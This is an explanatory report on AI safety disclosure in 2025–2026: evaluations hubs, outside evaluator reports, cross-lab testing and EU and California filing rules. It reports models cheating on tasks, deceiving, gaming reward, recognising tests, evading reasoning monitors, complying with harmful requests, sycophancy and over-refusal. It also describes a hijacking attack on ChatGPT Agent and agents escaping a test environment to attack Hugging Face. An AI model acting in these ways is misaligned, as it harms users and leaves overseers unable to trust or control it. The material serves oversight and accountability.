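| Answering harmless requests | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 to 0.85 |
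| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Hallucination rate on short questions | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| Hallucination rate on questions about people | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| OpenAI's rules against the user's | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| OpenAI's rules against the developer's | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| Developer's rules against the user's | 0.15 to 0.77 |

The side-by-side format makes the unflattering numbers easier to notice than they would be in separate cards. The first row isn't very informative because nearly every model gets the same score. OpenAI calls such a test saturated.

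OpenAI called the hub's contents a "subset" of its safety tests and a "snapshot", and sent readers to its system cards and framework assessments for a fuller picture. None of the hub's four groups of tests covers biological weapons, hacking skills or AI research. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share, so nobody can be sure that it will publish all its concerns.

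For models that have a system card, the hub is mostly repetition, since OpenAI states that the hub's tests are in its system cards. The GPT-4.5 card, for example, has the same two measures of refusal as the hub and adds two sets of test prompts, one of toxic conversations and one of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The hub did add information about older models, because it listed dated versions of GPT-4o separately, and a card written for launch day can't cover how later versions behave.

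The scores on the hub also don't always match the cards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gave those two models and the older o1 scores of 0.96 or 0.97 on StrongReject, but no model scored above 0.85 on the hub. The difference is probably due to the hub's stricter measure. The hub measured a model's safety against the most successful tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, while the card apparently used the share of all answers that were safe. Both measures are reasonable, but a reader comparing the two documents could easily think that OpenAI's models had become less safe within a month.

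### GPT-4.1 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, then included the model in the hub it launched 30 days later. The next table compares what OpenAI normally put in its system cards with what the public could find out about GPT-4.1 in 2025.

| Information | Available for GPT-4.1? | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | On the hub | 30 |
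| Resisting jailbreaks | On the hub | 30 |
| Hallucinations | On the hub | 30 |
| Following the right instructions | On the hub | 30 |
| Biological, hacking and AI research tests | Not on the hub | |
| Safety when users upload images | Not on the hub | |
| Findings from red teaming before release | Not on the hub | |
| OpenAI's reasons for judging the release safe | Not on the hub | |
| Outside tests of its behavior | In joint tests with Anthropic | 135 |

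The information in the first four rows moved elsewhere, with a month's delay. The delay mattered for the businesses that Jurinčić of SplxAI expected to switch from GPT-4o. His team had struggled to write security instructions, and the hub's tests of conflicting instructions cover much the same problem. Businesses that switched in the first month did so without those scores.

The next four rows list items that the hub didn't replace, and the first is the most serious. OpenAI had published dangerous-capability findings for GPT-4.5 less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1 came out. The o3 card suggested that GPT-4.1 was probably below OpenAI's thresholds too, but readers had no GPT-4.1 scores to check that against.

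The last row comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) announced the results on 27 August. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, reasoning models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 resisted jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1 was susceptible to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The public learned this from a competitor's tests four and a half months after GPT-4.1's release. A system card in April might have contained a similar warning, since OpenAI routinely tests its models for jailbreaks.

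### Whether old scores survive an update

A system card is a fixed, dated document, so a reader can return to it years later and see what the company knew at launch. A web page that changes can provide current information, but updates can erase the earlier record. OpenAI said it would replace tests once they became saturated, and in the hub's description it didn't promise to keep old scores or list its changes.

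The tests did change. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI called its standard test of disallowed content saturated and said it planned to stop publishing it. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a set of personal study notes on a later version of the page, lists a harder new set of multi-turn conversations, a "verified" version of the short factual questions, and tests in which a user tries to get a math tutor to give away the answer. A hallucination rate from the verified questions isn't comparable with one from May 2025, even under the same heading.

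OpenAI also re-tests older models. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, warned that the scores for earlier models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. This matters little for most models because their launch scores remain in the original cards, but GPT-4.1 has no card. If OpenAI overwrites or removes GPT-4.1's May 2025 scores, they will survive only in archived copies of the page and in news reports, and eWEEK's article gives ranges for all the models together.

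By August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's main safety page was sending readers to a newer site that it called the deployment safety hub. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists system cards and updates to them. Each document stays on the site as a separate item, so earlier records don't disappear, but the site lacks the table comparing models' scores that had made the 2025 hub useful to someone choosing between models.

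### Web pages that summarize the cards

Anthropic's transparency hub, by contrast, gives readers a short report on the abilities, safety tests and safeguards of whichever model they choose. Anthropic (2025) described these reports as condensed versions of its longer technical assessments. By 3 June, 12 days after the release of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it had published one for each. By the replacement test, the hub repeats existing content, as Anthropic intended. It spares readers a 123-page card, and if Anthropic took it down, the public would lose convenience but very little information.

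OpenAI has since adopted a similar format for its most capable model. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a *Safety overview* (2026) that starts with the most important points. The first is that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which OpenAI explains in plain language as finding unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the 2025 cards, the equivalent sentence was often many pages in.

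### Developers with neither

Several developers, including Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, published no risk report or evaluations hub for their 2025 models. For most of them, the thin safety documentation in their cards and technical reports was nearly all they published themselves. For example, xAI's short Grok 4 card had no companion document explaining why the model's biology and hacking scores were acceptable.

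Meta's omission matters most because anyone who accepts its license can download Llama 4. A separate report would have been a natural place for the test results missing from the card, as *CyberSecEval 3* was for Llama 3. OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss in August, four months after Llama 4 came out. Meta could have used the same method from then on, but it published no equivalent for Llama 4.

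## Reports written by outside evaluators

Anyone can test a public model and publish the results, even if its developer publishes little about it, and a few organizations get access before release. In 2025, though, outsiders published the most about models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already documented their models better than most companies.

### How an outside report comes about

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, or to see more of it than an ordinary customer can. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for such access and includes excerpts from its contracts.

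OpenAI gives evaluators early versions of a model and some of its own test results. For some tests it also provides a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests too, or access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. In return, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some decline the money. METR accepts free access but takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

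OpenAI also reviews and approves what evaluators publish, to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. One contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator that found something alarming in an unreleased model would need OpenAI's consent to tell the public. Another excerpt lifts the confidentiality rules for noncommercial research on publicly released versions.

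METR wrote that OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. The two had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential information, not conclusions about risk, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

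METR also published a dated log of its access. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November, and the report came out on 19 November. METR therefore had at most a week to collect its main results.

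### METR's report on GPT-5

METR's report on GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR had spent three weeks assessing whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and copy itself without human help, or mislead researchers about its abilities and sabotage their work. METR tentatively concluded that all of these were unlikely, and would also be unlikely for a successor that improved on GPT-5 as much as GPT-5 had improved on o3.

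METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The uncertainty range for GPT-5 was 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

OpenAI included these conclusions and several of METR's caveats in the GPT-5 system card, so the separate report mostly added the evidence behind them. It includes examples of GPT-5 cheating on tasks, an analysis of the model's abilities and checks on the time horizon. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases of cheating.

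METR saw GPT-5's reasoning in only some of its tests. An AI monitor searched 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose and found no clear evidence. But when METR's staff read some of the runs, they found that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being tested, and once correctly identified the test. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, so a capable enough model could have faked the results. METR thought GPT-5 was far from capable of this, partly because of what OpenAI had told it about the model's training.

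METR also raised a problem that a faster report would not have solved. The risks it was studying can arise inside the company before release, for example if someone steals the model. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would have passed before METR got access.

Other outside evaluators' results appear only as summaries in the card, but they sometimes differ from OpenAI's own. OpenAI judged GPT-5 about as good as o3 at hacking. The security company Pattern Labs found GPT-5 better, because it completed several challenges that o3 had failed. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

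Apollo Research found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs meant to provoke deception, half the rate for o3. It also found some evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test. If so, the 4% may understate how often it would deceive outside tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Outsiders can also check a developer's argument without testing the model. Buck, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued on the forum LessWrong that generating facts about a model and analyzing the evidence take quite different skills. METR mainly analyzed the evidence in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.

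According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review process took about ten weeks. On 20 August, Anthropic sent METR the draft report with its proposed redactions. It later shared an internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no training had secretly reduced the model's abilities, and then asked for more detail on five subjects.

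One of these questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and acknowledged this publicly.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, but it listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide dangerous motives without reasoning about how to hide them, and that monitors would probably notice this reasoning. METR thought the model might have learned in training not to write such thoughts down. For much the same reason, it thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 had behaved well in the alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic also hadn't explained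 how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data, which METR thought might be fairly easy at a company without precautions.

The Opus 4 system card had named outside testers but given few of their results. The review gave the public an outside opinion of Anthropic's reasoning and an assurance that the redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

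METR disclosed the limits of its review. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions or verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had interviewed only one. METR had to take many claims on trust, and it said its methods would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the review. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

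An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Readers of the final version can see that Anthropic dealt with many of them, but not what they all were. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how they differed.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models on 27 August 2025. They used the interfaces that ordinary developers use, but each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

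Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the largest test, one Claude model invented situations and played the user in long conversations, and another scored the answers, usually without being told which model had written them. Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. When the standing instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event, and in most cases the simulated user did not have to do more than ask.

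Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the most serious cases, which were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be having delusions.

GPT-4.1 had no system card, so the public learned a good deal from Anthropic's tests about how it behaved under pressure. In one test, it gave a detailed answer to a question about weaponizing anthrax. That result doesn't replace the missing biological evaluation, because Anthropic didn't measure whether the answer would help a novice.

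OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The two models followed a developer's instructions better than any others when a user tried to override those instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. OpenAI saw the refusals as a sign that the models could recognize their own uncertainty, but thought the refusals made the models less useful.

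Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use any test that relies on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's test conversations with conflicting instructions came from people who had attacked OpenAI's own models, so the test could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

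The results also came out late, 97 days after Claude Opus 4 and 133 days after o3. People choosing a model to use in ChatGPT or a new product got most of the information after OpenAI had released GPT-5, a newer option.

### Testing by government institutes

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) appeared on 12 September, 36 days after GPT-5's release. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

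CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It at first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had seen the product before release but did this testing on the released version, so the flaws had reached the public.

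The UK institute started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it access to helpful-only models, the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse, and unreleased versions of the safeguards. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes and further training of the monitors.

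These findings gave the public an unusually concrete account of how outside testing changed a product, but the account is OpenAI's and includes no figures for how often the institute's attacks succeeded. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. The wording suggests the institute could still find one, though OpenAI expects the alarms would get a real attacker banned first.

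In the contents of its GPT-5.5 card, from 2026, OpenAI listed separate sections on each institute's hacking evaluations.

### Which releases had an outside report

The table below covers the same 13 releases as the earlier table of publication lags. It includes METR's published reports and reviews and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, but not results that appear only in a developer's own documents. Smaller evaluators may have published reports that would fill some of the gaps.

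| Release | Developer's card | Outside report | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 22 days late | None found | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At launch | METR | 39 |
| GPT-4.5 | At launch | METR | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days late, first version thin | None found | |
| Llama 4 | Within days, thin | None found | |
| GPT-4.1 | None | Anthropic's tests | 135 |
| o3 | At launch | METR; Anthropic's tests | 0; 133 |
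| Claude Opus 4 | At launch | OpenAI's tests; METR's review | 97; 159 |
| Grok 4 | At least 42 days late, short | None found | |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | At launch | None found | |
| GPT-5 | At launch | METR | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | At launch | None found | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At launch | None found | |

Six of the 13 releases had an outside report. Five were among the eight with a full card at launch. The sixth was GPT-4.1, one of the five with a late, thin or missing card, and its outside report came more than four months after release.

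METR's own list has the same bias. Its nine entries for 2025 include six partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR also evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 that summer, but the list has no report on either model or on Llama 4.

The other three entries cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. In these cases, outsiders helped most where developers had published the least, since neither DeepSeek's R1 report nor Alibaba's documents for Qwen3-Max contained any dangerous-capability tests. But METR's reports concern what models can do on their own, so they don't replace missing tests on biological weapons. METR could also have downloaded and tested Llama 4 without Meta's permission, but it may not have thought the model capable enough to be worth the effort.

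Outside evaluators' results for a model can appear in a competitor's documentation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested xAI's Grok 4 for comparison while evaluating GPT-5, and the results are in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, Grok 4 scored 51.4%, GPT-5 scored 53.7% and human experts averaged 30.8%. xAI's own card had no human comparison. OpenAI has added material to the GPT-5 card since August 2025, so the Grok 4 scores may not have been in the original version.

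### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. A company that dislikes a report may also give the evaluator less access next time. One reader of Buck's LessWrong post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that didn't expose fraud at the energy company Enron because Enron was too valuable a client. None of the 2025 reports shows that an evaluator softened a conclusion, but readers would find that hard to detect.

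A company can also refuse access, which Buck said creates a dilemma for evaluators. If they make their best guess about a secretive company, a company with bad practices does better by revealing nothing. If they assume the worst, the company can dismiss them as uninformed. For example, the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the project less credible as a result.

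Since November 2025, outsiders have known that OpenAI must approve reports based on special access, and METR prints a notice about this at the top of its reports on OpenAI's models. Publishing these terms lets readers discount the findings accordingly, but OpenAI can still veto a report. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams (METR, 2026).

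The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement but said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Buck noted that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare and didn't attribute some of the report's information to particular ones. This may have been necessary to get them to take part.

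Independent funding addresses another part of the problem. METR takes no payment from developers, and Buck said Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want a waiting period before people move between developers and evaluators.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to try to avoid depending on developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. According to iAfrica, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such side-by-side figures, for companies that METR's 2025 reports had left out, would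 have been useful when Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

Testing of this kind needs little more than ordinary access to a model, so it can't show how a company trained the model or what it left out of its own report. METR learned about the training pressure on Opus 4 only because Anthropic agreed to answer its questions. Gray Swan pays for its own evaluations but still has ties to the industry. It developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, although it also reported that one of Nvidia's models was the easiest to hijack with hidden instructions, at 94.3%.

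## Documents filed with governments

Outside evaluators learn only what a developer agrees to tell them, but public authorities can demand answers. In 2025, new duties for AI developers took effect in the European Union, and California passed its own law. The EU filing calls for far more detail than most system cards gave that year, but developers send the most detailed documents to officials, and the public gets a summary at best.

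The table includes California's framework and transparency report, which developers publish rather than file, because the same law requires them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Since | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the OECD's questionnaire | Any organization that volunteers | OECD | February 2025 | The answers |
| EU Model Report | Signatories of the EU's code | EU AI Office | August 2025 | A summary, under conditions |
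| EU serious incident reports | Signatories of the EU's code | AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | August 2025 | Nothing required |
| California framework and transparency report | Large developers (framework), all frontier developers (transparency report) | The public | January 2026 | Both documents, minus redactions |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Nothing |
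| California safety incident reports | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | An anonymized annual report from 2027 |

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. The European Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

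The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts finished on 10 July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

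Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, and how the versions on the market differ in risk, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts);
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the argument would fail;
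- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with the method, the scoring, any human comparison and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards against misuse, their limitations, and the security measures against theft;
- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using any;
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

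Several of these items would have filled gaps in the 2025 cards. Meta would have had to supply the weapons and hacking results it left out of the Llama 4 card. Google would have had to explain how the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed in risk. The random samples go beyond even the Claude Opus 4 card, because they let an official read the model's output and judge whether the score was fair.

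The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any important changes in the wider risks. Even officials may therefore have to wait three weeks for the test results, about as long as the public waited for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

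A signatory must update its report when something seriously undermines the report's argument, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. Google followed the opposite order in May 2025, when it moved developers to a new Gemini 2.5 Pro three days before updating the model card. For its most capable models, a signatory also sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month.

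### When the public gets a summary

Signatories publish a summarized version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company does, at least at first. A company could argue that publishing a summary would not reduce risk because the AI Office already has the full report. Critics could answer that outside researchers catch errors officials miss, which would make publication necessary for nearly every model.

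When a company does publish, it has to give only "high-level descriptions" of its risk assessment results and safeguards. It can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code sets a deadline for the full report but not for the summary. A page saying that the company tested for weapons and cyber risks and found them acceptable might be enough, and the Llama 4 card already came close to that.

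The code requires no public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already dealt with. OpenAI could perhaps have used this exemption for GPT-4.1, which did worse than its reasoning models on many benchmarks. It would have had to justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it could still have released the model without a system card, as it did in April 2025.

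Signatories also report serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. It updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. The code doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

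### California's public and confidential documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

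SB 53 sets a deadline, which the voluntary commitments lacked. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified model, according to Public.law's copy of the statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have struggled to use that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro after opening the model to all its free users. A company might still try to use it for a smaller "experimental" release.

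The report required by California's law covers basics such as the model's supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but unlike signatories of the EU code, they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

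SB 53 regulates the report's timing much more tightly than its quality. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which it described as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no standard for the explanation. A card like the one xAI wrote for Grok 4 might pass, although xAI would have to publish it by launch day. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this choice, arguing that disclosure rules leave companies room to experiment, while technical requirements would be based on hypothetical harms.

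SB 53's threshold depends on how much computing went into a model, not on how the model ranks against its rivals, so the argument OpenAI used for GPT-4.1 wouldn't work under the law. But outsiders usually can't check the computing figure, because most companies keep it private. If a company released a model without a report and said it was under the threshold, readers would mostly have to take its word for it.

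Two other kinds of document go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One summarizes the risks of models that a company uses internally, including models it hasn't released. These summaries matter because some risks arise inside the company before release, as METR had pointed out about GPT-5. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, quotes the rule that a large developer sends a summary of "any assessment" of this risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing.

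The other kind of filing is a report of a critical safety incident. Developers have 15 days to file one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Anyone else can report an incident through the same portal.

SB 53 exempts both the safety incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state records, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year, beginning on 1 January 2027, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* describes that report as covering safety incidents. There is no similar report for the summaries of internal risk, so the public may never see any version of them.

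Anonymizing the annual report also prevents readers from using it to learn whether a specific model caused an incident, unless the incident is so well known that they can identify the company anyway.

### What reached the public in 2025

Very little of this documentation reached the public in 2025. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so it produced no filings or required reports. The EU's duties began on 2 August and didn't cover the worst-documented models. Ten of the year's 13 best-known releases came out before that date, including all five with a late, thin or missing card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think one day before it.

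GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out with cards after the EU rules took effect in August. The rules may have helped, since a company that has to finish a full risk assessment for the EU by release can publish a shorter version with little extra work. Google's separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro contained roughly what the code specifies for a public summary. But Claude Opus 4 and o3 also had cards at launch, well before August, and three releases are too few to show that the rules caused the improvement.

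The OECD's scheme was the only one of the three that made developers' whole submissions public that year. Participants all answer the same questions, in their own words, on subjects ranging from risk assessment and information security to incident management and the labeling of AI-generated content. The common questions make companies' policies easier to compare than they are in system cards, where each developer chooses its own headings.

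For the replacement test, however, the answers are nearly useless, because they cover an organization's general practices and not a particular model.

### California's first year

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the main allegations that a company broke SB 53. The allegations depend on the law's requirement that large developers write their own safety frameworks and follow them.

In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, and the framework calls for special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained its reading in the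 model's safety report. Vague wording makes it easier for a company to keep its commitments and harder for others to prove a breach.

The second complaint concerned missing risk tiers. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each.

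OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The cards included ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated that risk in July, when they escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

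The four categories are also the four risks that signatories to the EU's code must assess, and the code also uses the term "tiers". OpenAI may well have reported the missing tiers to the AI Office in its Model Reports. If so, the information moved from a public document required by one government to a confidential document filed with another, and no one outside OpenAI and the AI Office could tell.

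The Midas Project made its case by comparing two public documents and noticing that something was missing. Outsiders can't do that with the summaries of internal risk or with a Model Report.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the case shows that officials can also struggle to get information. The state had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

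OpenAI disputes these allegations. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to the same article, so it isn't a straightforward test of SB 53.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this because a state official chose to include it in a lawsuit, when the anonymized report on incidents was still weeks away.

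### Proposals to strengthen the law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more patient view of SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later legislation, and it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. In the report's view, California has not finished setting up the government checks. The state still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. It also has to decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

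One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while an adviser now works at OpenAI. These moves are openly listed and don't make the assessment wrong, but the ties to both government and industry are relevant to its judgment that SB 53 is "a critical first step".

A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had pointed out more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news coverage, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's first year fits that prediction fairly well. A watchdog and journalists drew attention to the missing tiers, and the attorney general began investigating after an attack that had already made headlines.

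An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year, who would check whether they were following their own safety protocols and send a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement. In September 2026, California created a registration system for AI auditors, but developers still don't have to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

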